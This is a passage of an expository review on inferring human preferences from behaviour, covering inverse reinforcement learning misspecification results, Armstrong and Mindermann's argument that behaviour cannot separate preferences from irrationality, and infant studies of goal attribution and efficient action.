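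They measured the error with a *STARC distance*, which ignores potential shaping and the scale of the rewards. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

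Suppose a woman can have a biscuit today or a cake tomorrow. Her rewards are 0 for the biscuit and 1 for the cake, and her discount factor is 0.9 per day, so waiting for the cake is better by 0.9. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could explain her choices perfectly with rewards of −178.9 for the biscuit and −200 for the cake, because the cake is then worth −178 today, again 0.9 more than the biscuit. If an assistant kept these rewards but corrected the discount factor to 0.9, the cake would be worth −180 today, and the assistant would give her the biscuit. An observer who assumed 0.899 could make the same mistake with rewards about ten times as large in magnitude.

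Transition probabilities cause a similar problem. An agent's choices depend on the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes, so the choices do not reveal how the reward is divided among those outcomes. If the observer has the probabilities slightly wrong, a division that fits the observed behaviour can give the wrong average.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. A woman with β = 1 chooses coffee 50.25% of the time if she prefers it to tea by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if she prefers tea by the same amount, so a measurement error of half a percentage point would be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, even a slight error in the observed policy leaves nearly opposite rankings possible.

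These theorems describe the worst case. The STARC distance does not account for how strong a preference is, so it counts getting the woman's preference between coffee and tea backwards as the largest possible error, even though the mistake would hardly matter to her. An observer who favoured small rewards would also reject −178.9 and −200. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the bad cases, provided the true reward function is not excluded. Their results rule out a general guarantee but do not show how often IRL fails in practice.

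### Learning the bias from data

Since assuming the wrong bias can lead to serious errors, the observer could try to learn the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

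Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. It took a map and a reward function and produced a policy, and the researchers could adjust either the network or the rewards until the policy matched the demonstrator's. Since a sufficiently flexible planner can fit any behaviour with any reward function, as the next section explains, they needed further assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, and each adds one more assumption:

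- The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The second assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards, then adjusts planner and rewards together.

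They tested both on simulated demonstrators in mazes. The demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version with Boltzmann noise. To score the results, they gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured what share of the maximum reward it obtained.

On average, the first algorithm scored 89.5% and the second 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when trained to assume Boltzmann noise and 67.0% when trained to assume optimality. Learning the bias therefore gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the better fixed assumption. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network lowered scores by about as much, as the results for the optimal demonstrator show.

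| Method | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Second algorithm | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Second algorithm without the initial training on optimal behaviour | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The best predictor of the demonstrator's actions recovered almost none of the reward, as Steinhardt and Evans had warned could happen. Several actions are often equally good in these mazes, which makes high accuracy difficult. Without the initial training, nothing steered the algorithm towards a planner that pursues rewards rather than avoiding them.

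The exact planner also scored 96–99% for four of the five biased demonstrators when their choices had no noise, even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer can do well in these mazes by finding the square where the demonstrator ends up, which would make the mazes an easy test for an observer who ignores bias. Noise was a much bigger problem for the exact planner, which scored only 8.7% for a demonstrator that was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise.

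### Setting a limit on how bad the mistakes are

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer reward functions without specifying or learning the bias. For each demonstrator, the observer states an upper limit on how much reward the demonstrator's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour, and keeps every reward function under which the loss is within that limit.

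Suppose the observer knows that the woman who eats a doughnut on 80% of days loses at most 1 unit a day on average by choosing the worse option. If the café is better, she loses the difference on 80% of days, so it can be better by at most 1.25 units. If the doughnut is better, she loses the difference on 20% of days, so it can be better by at most 5 units. Unlike the Boltzmann observer from the start of this section, this observer can't rule out a preference for the café.

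Observing several demonstrators who share a reward function narrows down what that function could be, because it must be consistent with every demonstrator's limits. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators' mistakes differ in ways that rule out the wrong reward functions, the observer can closely approximate the set of reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

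In one experiment, a grid contained 20 shortcuts and each demonstrator knew only one of them. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with demonstrators for all 20 shortcuts. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it learned from what most demonstrators did, and most of them missed any given shortcut.

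The method relies on knowing how much reward people lose through their mistakes, rather than on a theory of those mistakes. It also needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions, since giving everything the same reward satisfies every limit on that loss. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

When the limits are unknown, they recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. If the woman really values the café 1 unit more than the doughnut, her habit loses her 0.8 units a day. An observer who set the limit at 0.5 would conclude that she values the café at most 0.625 units more, which excludes the true value.

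## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The observers in the previous section who coped with an unknown bias knew the agent's rewards in some tasks, assumed that it was nearly optimal, or knew a limit on how much reward its mistakes lost. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer always needs some knowledge or assumption of this kind. Watching the agent for longer cannot replace it, and they argue that preferring simple explanations cannot either.

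### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner, biases included, as a function p. The observer looks for a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward function, that fits the policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer is assumed to know the environment and the agent's whole policy (what it would do in every possible situation), so further observation could add nothing.

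Suppose the woman with the weakness for doughnuts faces only two situations. At her desk, she can order lunch from the vegetarian café or order a doughnut, and she orders from the café. Outside the doughnut shop, she can walk on to the café or buy a doughnut, and she buys the doughnut. Each row of the table shows a planner and a reward function that together produce exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Café, at her desk | Doughnut, at her desk | Café, outside the shop | Doughnut, outside the shop |
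|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted: picks the best option at her desk, but always takes the doughnut outside the shop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite of tempted: picks the worst option at her desk, but always takes the doughnut outside the shop | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
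| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Most people would choose the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs *degenerate*. With the indifferent planner, the woman wants nothing. With the greedy planner, she wants exactly what she does in each situation and never makes a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, she hates everything she does and gets every choice wrong.

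There are many possibilities besides these five, because every reward function fits every policy. Any reward function can be paired with the indifferent planner, which produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. The observer therefore cannot even rule out that the woman's only wish is to go hungry. The observer can rule out some planners, but only those that would not produce the observed policy under any reward function.

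Bayes' rule does not avoid the problem. To work out how probable the policy is under a given reward function, the observer has to add up the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The observer must choose a prior P(p) over planners before the behaviour can provide evidence about the reward function R. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a known β puts all of that prior on one planner.

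### Half of the worst possible loss

An assistant that has to act for the woman might try to hedge between the reward functions that fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can achieve little, using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

Everitt and colleagues studied robots whose reward signals may be wrong. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading whenever the robot stands there. If any kind of error is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Their proof pairs each possible reward function with its opposite.

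The same proof is short for an assistant that knows nothing about the woman's rewards. The *regret* of a policy is how much less value it gets than the best policy would. Any policy the assistant follows is worth as much under R as it costs under −R, so those two terms cancel when we add up the regrets:

Regret under R + regret under −R = best possible value under R − worst possible value under R

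The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of that or more. So whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret any policy could have.

Suppose the assistant must order ten lunches, knowing only that the woman gets a reward of 1 from one of the two meals and 0 from the other. If it orders from the café every time, it may lose nothing or all 10. If it orders five of each, it loses 5 either way, and no other plan can guarantee a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar limit for any sufficiently varied set of possible reward functions.

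The theorem concerns only the worst case. An assistant with some reason to think the woman prefers the café can do much better on average. Everitt and colleagues had also already proved the theorem. An anonymous reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) pointed this out in comments published with the paper, and recommended more emphasis on the argument about simplicity.

### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

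Observers can usually avoid results like this by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any way, but "add two each time" is a shorter rule than most alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length K of the shortest program that outputs a given object. One might hope that an explanation based on temptation and a liking for the café would need a shorter program than the bizarre alternatives.

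But the degenerate pairs are almost as short as any pair that fits can be. A program for any such pair becomes a program for the policy once we add an instruction to apply p to R, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy, in turn, becomes a degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For the indifferent planner p_π, we only have to make the program ignore its input and add a reward of zero. For every pair (p, R) that fits, therefore,

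K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs satisfy the same inequality.

The opposite of the true pair (p, R) is also about as short as the true pair itself. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The opposite pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same policy, −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and writing it takes only two extra minus signs.

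Both results are proven, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, but for some languages that length is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results only for languages in which a short list of operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, adds at most c to the length. They call such a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough", which is the semi-formal part of the argument. A NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft complained that the results would mean little if c were large. The restriction seems mild, because most ordinary programming languages need only a few lines for each operation.

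Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. This is a conjecture, and they give three reasons for it:

- A reasonable pair has to say how large each bias is in every situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The pair would have to specify why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
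- People disagree about what is rational, so choosing a pair takes information that is not in the policy. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in experiments on choices between gambles changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument.
- Nobody has found a simple way of getting from behaviour to preferences, despite a very long search.

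These reasons suggest that a reasonable pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest way to write down the woman's policy might be to write down what she wants and how she goes wrong, just as the shortest way to list a planet's positions is to give the law of gravity and a starting point. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable pair. That could be enough to favour the reasonable pair, because under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves a program's probability. A pair ten bits shorter would be about 1,000 times as probable. The proofs do not rule this out, so the claim that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair depends on the conjecture.

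The result about opposites is harder to avoid. Economists write utilities to maximize and control engineers write costs to minimize, and neither convention is obviously shorter. In a language with a short command for finding the smallest number in a list but not the largest, the opposite pair could even be shorter. So an observer who split the woman's behaviour in the right place could still get the sign of her preferences wrong.

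*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that a physicist can use either of two versions of general relativity, because they make identical predictions. An assistant that acts on a reward function cannot treat R and −R as interchangeable, even if both fit the observed behaviour equally well, because serving them leads to opposite results. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* similarly argues that the problem should be taken more seriously than Descartes's demon, because most sceptical arguments turn out to be irrelevant in practice, whereas an AI system that acts on the wrong preferences could do real damage.

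### Hume and normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The philosopher David Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some further assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the agent's behaviour as the "is" and its reward function as the "ought". They call the further assumptions *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

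The comparison with Hume suits some purposes better than others. If preferences are inner causes of choices, as Hausman holds, then "she wants the café" is a claim about what is the case, and the difficulty is that her behaviour provides too little evidence for it. But an assistant that intends to serve her must also decide whether to follow what she wants at her desk or what she wants outside the shop, which is closer to Hume's question.

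Advertising raises the same problem. Suppose a system shows a woman an advertisement and she buys the product. She may be rational and want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden what she wants. Both explanations fit everything she does, with and without the advertisement. A system that assumes she is rational will infer that she wants the product and may show her more such advertisements.

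### Watching the agent in more environments

An observer who knows the planner can remove most of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL, including that from potential shaping, by watching the agent in other environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. But the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument can already cover every environment, and both the indifferent planner and the opposite of the true pair still fit it.

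Observing the woman in more environments helps if the observer assumes that an action in a given state brings her the same reward in each of them. Suppose she always turns right at a certain corner, then starts turning left when a new alley opens further on. A greedy planner looks only at the immediate reward, so with fixed rewards it would still turn right. Her switch therefore rules out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, but not the indifferent planner or the opposite pair. It is often reasonable to assume that someone's wants are stable over a few weeks, as long as the observer can tell when two situations are the same. Sen's dinner guest, who would not take the last apple, shows that this can be difficult.

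### Considering fewer planners

Most methods in the earlier sections consider only a small family of planners, but even one unknown parameter in the planner can leave the rewards ambiguous. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* needs an extra constraint on the rewards to separate their scale from β. If β can be negative, the observer cannot determine the sign of the rewards either. For example, a woman with β = 1 who values the café 1 unit more than a doughnut will choose the café 73% of the time, and so will a woman with β = −1 who values it 1 unit less.

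Observers exclude the second woman by requiring β to be positive. This normative assumption, that people tend to choose what they want, is reasonable for most choices but fails for someone who buys a doughnut on 80% of days and would rather not. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, even arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

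Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without describing the planner, using examples of behaviour whose rewards they know. They prove that with enough data its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows, if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. This assumption is reasonable for a robot learning more tasks like those it was trained on. It is less safe, as with calibrating β, if researchers get the examples by assigning people goals.

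A weaker assumption is that people learn from experience. It comes from a reader's comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The reader imagines a toddler who chooses between a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the toddler reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. An observer who assumes that choices move towards what the agent wants over time can infer a preference for cupcakes without assuming that the early choices were good ones. The assumption suits choices with quick and obvious results. It would fail for the smoker in Evans and colleagues' example, who has had thousands of chances to learn and still smokes every day.

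### Counting computation time

A short program can take a very long time to run, but a brain has to act quickly. The greedy planner seems to waste time, because it must check every action against the policy, running the policy once for each, to find the action with the highest reward. An observer could therefore prefer pairs that are both short and fast.

The indifferent planner passes this test easily, because it ignores the reward function and takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner also does well under a common measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. With 1,000 possible actions, the extra running time would add only about 10 bits. Under a measure that adds the running time itself, the penalty would be much larger. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid this larger penalty. If the planner can read the reward function's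 code, it can detect that the code contains the policy and run the policy once.

Counting computation time adds a reasonable assumption about brains, but that assumption has no bearing on what people want. Counting time might make the conjecture about reasonable pairs less plausible, if the fastest way to compute a person's behaviour uses that person's goals. It would not help with the opposite pair, because a minus sign takes almost no time to compute.

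### Agreement about who is irrational

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake. These judgements often agree, which seems puzzling if the theorem is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn by observation alone. Some of these assumptions may appear very early, since infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently.

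An AI system could learn the assumptions from people's judgements. The normative assumption would then be that people are right where they agree. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares such judgements with Dennett's intentional stance, which has a different purpose. Dennett's observer attributes wants to someone in order to predict what they will do, and can check the prediction, whereas an observer who attributes wants in order to satisfy them has no similar check.

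Relying on agreement is reasonable in everyday cases. People who watch a friend pull at a door marked "push" are almost certainly right that the friend wants to get in, partly because their minds work much like the friend's. Agreement is less trustworthy when it concerns unfamiliar agents or biases that most people have. Psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and people are poor at noticing their own.

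### Asking the agent

If an observer asks the woman whether she regrets the doughnut, her answer is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes it. Under the opposite planner, she would give the answer that serves her wishes worst. To use her answer, the observer must assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

Probably the most natural normative assumption is that people's answers to questions about what they want reflect what they want, and people rely on it every day. It is not completely safe, since even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. The observer also has to assume something about how wants produce answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in the way assumed by an algorithm that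 learns a reward function from their comparisons. If this works, it makes the assumption about how wants produce answers more accurate, but the observer still has to assume that the answers reflect what people want.

### Looking inside the agent

Behaviour sometimes lacks the information an observer needs to infer preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether hitting back reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental processes behind it, which the video does not show.

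Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which such knowledge would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand beats. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites, but in both cases she acts rationally on what she believes.

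If we could read Alice's decision process as a program, we might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above 50%. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call when it is below 50%. Either discovery would tell us what she wants only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the quantities in a brain don't come with labels.

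Even fully understanding an agent's mechanism may not let us separate its preferences from its irrationality. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose complete program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button. The switch could be like brain surgery that stops the agent from pursuing its real goal, like release from a tiresome obligation, or like a change in what it enjoys. A reader objected that such an agent has no preferences, any more than a retractable pen does. On this view, an agent has a reward function only if it works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the actions that score best.

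That is also a normative assumption, since it defines what counts as a preference. It is reasonable for a chess program that scores positions before it moves. It fits people less well, because many of their values shift with circumstances, as the button-presser's actions do, and it is unclear whether their brains contain anything like a score.

### Unlimited data and no theory of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without the theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The observer must find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers even this simplified problem wide open.

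The difficulty appears when an AI system is supposed to do better than the people it learns from, because it then needs to know which parts of their behaviour were mistakes. More data and better predictions don't show this, since they bring a model closer to reproducing all of the behaviour, mistakes included. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's errors "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes the hope of inferring the errors and the goals together, then discarding the errors, and notes that this also requires additional assumptions.

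Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving to a destination. They probably do not work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much harder to say what a person who made no mistakes would do. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce. Reproductive success may therefore be the most principled answer to the question of what the brain is optimizing, but most people would not want an assistant to pursue it for them. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that this question is not well defined than to answer it.

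## How infants attribute goals and expect efficient action

Psychologists have studied infants to look for the kind of shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because infants have had little time to learn about agents. By about six months, infants treat a reach as aimed at an object and expect an agent to take the shortest route that the obstacles allow. Psychologists disagree about where these expectations come from and whether infants who have them are thinking about minds.

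### What a longer look can show

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In a *habituation* procedure, the researcher repeats an event until the infant loses interest. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, ended each trial when the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for 60 seconds in total. They began the test once an infant's looking time over the latest three trials was less than half that over the first three.

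In a *violation of expectation* test, infants see two events, only one of which fits the expectation the researcher is testing for. If they look longer at the other event, the researcher concludes that it surprised them. But infants also look longer at things they haven't seen before. Researchers therefore try to make the surprising event more similar to what the infants have already seen, so that infants who reacted only to novelty would look longer at the expected event.

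Longer looking at one event shows that infants can tell the two events apart, but not why they looked longer. They might like fast movement, for example. Researchers check for this by showing the same test events to a second group that has watched something different beforehand. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because the infants may have had no expectation or missed something, or the study may have been too small. Most of these studies compare averages over about 20 infants whose looking times vary widely, so researchers can infer little about any one infant.

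### Reaching for a toy

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants aged six and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. The infants looked longer when it reached for the other toy, even though that movement was the one they had seen before (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*). They seemed to have understood the reach as aimed at a toy rather than a place. Other researchers have found the same effect at five months, but results with younger infants are mixed.

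Infants' reactions depend on whether the agent seems animate and the action seems purposeful. When an actor drops the back of her hand onto a toy, for instance, infants do not single out that toy. Woodward argues that contact alone cannot explain this pattern, even if repeated contact draws attention to a toy and makes a hand on a different toy look new.

### The jumping circle

Woodward's test concerns an agent's goal. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested how infants expect an agent to reach its goal. In their animation, described in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), a small circle repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across.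 Infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them.

A control group saw the same jumps, but with the rectangle placed where it did not block the way. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, so the first group was not simply drawn to jumping. Csibra and Gergely report the main effect at both nine and twelve months, and *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) cites a later study that found it at six and a half months.

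### Relating action, goal and constraints

Csibra and Gergely call the infants' reasoning *teleological*, meaning it explains an action by the outcome it leads to. The infant assumes that an agent pursues its goal through the most efficient action that physical constraints allow. Given any two of the action, the goal and the constraints, the infant can work out the third.

| The infant sees | The infant infers | Example |
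|---|---|---|
| Goal and constraints | Action | The circle will go straight once the rectangle has gone |
| Action and goal | Constraint | A jumping agent has a barrier in front of it, even if a screen hides the spot |
| Action and constraints | Goal | An agent that has not finished its action is heading for a particular object |

Researchers have found that infants make all three inferences by around the age of one. These inferences are a simple form of inverse planning in which the agent is assumed to be always efficient and never mistaken about its surroundings.

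An efficient action can also reveal a goal that repetition does not. If an agent approaches the only toy present and a second toy appears later, infants often show no expectation that the agent will stick with the first. One explanation was that infants know the agent's goal but cannot tell which toy it would prefer. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, tested this with 32 nine-month-olds who watched a red block approach a single object four times. Half saw the block go around a wall in its way, and the others saw it take the same curved path with no wall.

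A second object then appeared. Infants who had seen the wall looked for an average of 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old one. The other infants averaged 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, which did not differ reliably. Neither group had seen the block choose between the objects, so a lack of information about its preference cannot explain why only one group had an expectation. The detour probably helped because it made sense only if the block was trying to reach the object. In a further experiment, infants who saw the detour with a wall too short to justify it also did not look longer when the block went to the new object.

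Skerry and Spelke (2014) discuss a more basic objection, that infants might learn which paths agents take without any idea of a goal. They tested whether infants connect outcomes to feelings, and found that infants looked longer at an agent's negative reaction after the agent had reached its goal than after it had failed. An infant who knew only about paths would have no reason to find either reaction odder than the other.

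### With or without a mind

Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference between teleological and mental explanations with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by an earlier state of the chicken. Infants could predict the jumping circle's path using only a teleological explanation, for which they would need to represent the obstacle and the outcome but not what the circle wants or believes.

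On this account, children later turn goals into desires and constraints into beliefs, because a purely teleological observer cannot make sense of someone who acts on a false belief or is only pretending. Csibra and Gergely concede that their experiments cannot rule out that infants attribute desires from the start. They proposed testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks about beliefs. If teleological reasoning were only shorthand for reasoning about minds, these children should also have trouble with the jumping circle, but Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would not.

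Other psychologists credit infants with much more. According to Beier and Carey (2013), children under two reason about what agents attend to, perceive and even know. Torabian and Grossman review some of the evidence. In one study, an actor did not see that someone had moved her toy to another box. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she reached for the box that now contained the toy, as if they expected her to act on her false belief.

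*Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (Chuey, Asaba and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a study that measured which of two characters infants reached for, rather than their surprise. Fifteen-month-olds saw two toy rabbits watch a bear repeatedly take its favourite toy from a box. Someone then moved the toy to a second box. One rabbit opened the second box for the bear, while the other opened the first. When the rabbits had seen the move, 17 of 22 infants reached for the one that had opened the second box. When the rabbits had not seen it, 19 of 24 infants reached for the one that had opened the first box, where a rabbit trying to help would have looked.

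The philosopher Zawidzki argues that success on false-belief tasks shows only an enhanced teleological stance, in which infants divide behaviour into goals and sensible means without having a concept of belief. The experiment with the rabbits is difficult to explain unless infants can somehow keep track of what an agent has and hasn't seen, but the infants in it were more than a year old. Csibra and Gergely's simpler account is enough to explain how infants of six or nine months respond in the experiments on efficient paths.

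### Learning from one's own reaching

Woodward proposes that infants come to understand other people's goals partly by pursuing their own. Most begin to reach for and grasp objects between three and five months of age, which is also when they begin to pass her test.

Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) tested this by giving three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys by swiping at them. Infants who played with the mittens before watching another person reach for a toy treated the reach as aimed at the toy, but infants who watched first did not. Robson and Kuhlmeier note that watching someone else use the mittens does not have the same effect. Such experiments are important because, according to the review *The sticky mittens paradigm*, most of the other evidence linking infants' manual skills to their understanding of actions is descriptive or correlational.

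Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013), in *First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*, used the mittens to find out what the infants were learning. They tested 112 three-month-olds in five groups. Those who received training played with a ball and a toy bear for three minutes. All the infants then watched a person reach for a ball in an arc, usually over a barrier. In the test there was no barrier, and the person reached either in the same arc or straight for the ball.

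| Training | Arcs seen before the test | Infants | Looked longer at the arc in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky mittens | Over a barrier | 20 | Yes |
| Mittens without Velcro | Over a barrier | 20 | No |
| None | Over a barrier | 20 | No |
| Sticky mittens | Over a barrier | 26 | Yes |
| Sticky mittens | With the barrier out of the way | 26 | No |

The last two groups had the same training and saw the same test, but only the infants who had seen the person reach over a barrier looked longer at the arc. This helps to rule out two other explanations for why trained infants looked longer at it, namely that the arc was unlike the direct reaches they had just made, or that the training made them notice that the barrier had gone.

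The infants met no barriers during training, so the training probably didn't teach them that people reach around obstacles and otherwise reach straight. Skerry and colleagues suggest that it taught them something narrower, such as that a hand can pick up an object and carry it away. Once infants could recognize the goal of a reach, they could apply an expectation of efficiency that they already had. The researchers can't rule out that infants had already learned from their own movements to expect efficiency, but this seems doubtful because three-month-olds move so clumsily.

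Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) later found that three-month-olds with no training expected a person to reach efficiently when the person's touch changed the state of an object instead of moving it. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants of this age expect a reach to have a goal but do not assume that the goal is an object rather than a place. If this is right, three-month-olds fail Woodward's test because they don't yet know what people usually reach for, not because they lack the idea of a goal.

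Infants also attribute goals to actions that nobody could perform. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Infants attribute goals even to biomechanically impossible actions*, showed six- to eight-month-olds an arm that moved in ways no human arm can. The infants treated the arm's movements as directed at a goal, as long as the movements were physically efficient. The infants could not have learned about these movements by making them or seeing other people make them, though they may not have noticed that the movements were impossible.

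The importance of experience may depend on how complicated the action is. In *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation*, preschoolers and adults watched people grasp a hammer to pound a peg. Adults' eye movements, pupil size and brain activity showed that they distinguished efficient grips from inefficient ones. None of these measures showed this for the children, who were at an age when they have difficulty planning such grips themselves. An observer can see from the scene that a detour is too long, but recognizing an awkward grip requires knowing what the hand will have to do next.

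Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) point out in *Exploring infant action processing* that the competing theories are not mutually exclusive. Experience clearly helps infants recognize the goals of particular actions. But the claim that infants build the idea of a goal from their own successful reaches is much harder to defend, given what three-month-olds expect before they can reach.

### Agents that start out inefficient

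In most of these studies, infants who first see an agent act inefficiently have no particular expectations about how it will act later. This was true of the control group that watched the circle jump over nothing, the infants in Hernik and Southgate's study who saw a detour without a wall, and the trained infants in Skerry and colleagues' last group. The usual explanation is that a pointless detour gives infants no reason to attribute a goal, and without a goal they cannot judge which path would be efficient.

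Liu and Spelke asked whether these infants had stopped expecting efficient action from the agent altogether or only in that setting. They tested three groups of 20 six-month-olds. The infants saw a red ball with a smiling face move towards a blue cone. A barrier fell with a thud, and the ball backed away and jumped. In the test, a much lower barrier fell, and the ball either jumped just high enough to clear it or made the same high jump as before.

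| Before the test | During the test | Looking time, low jump | Looking time, high jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall barriers in the way | Low barrier in the way | 11.4 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Tall barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier beyond the cone | 12.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Tall barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier in the way | 10.2 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

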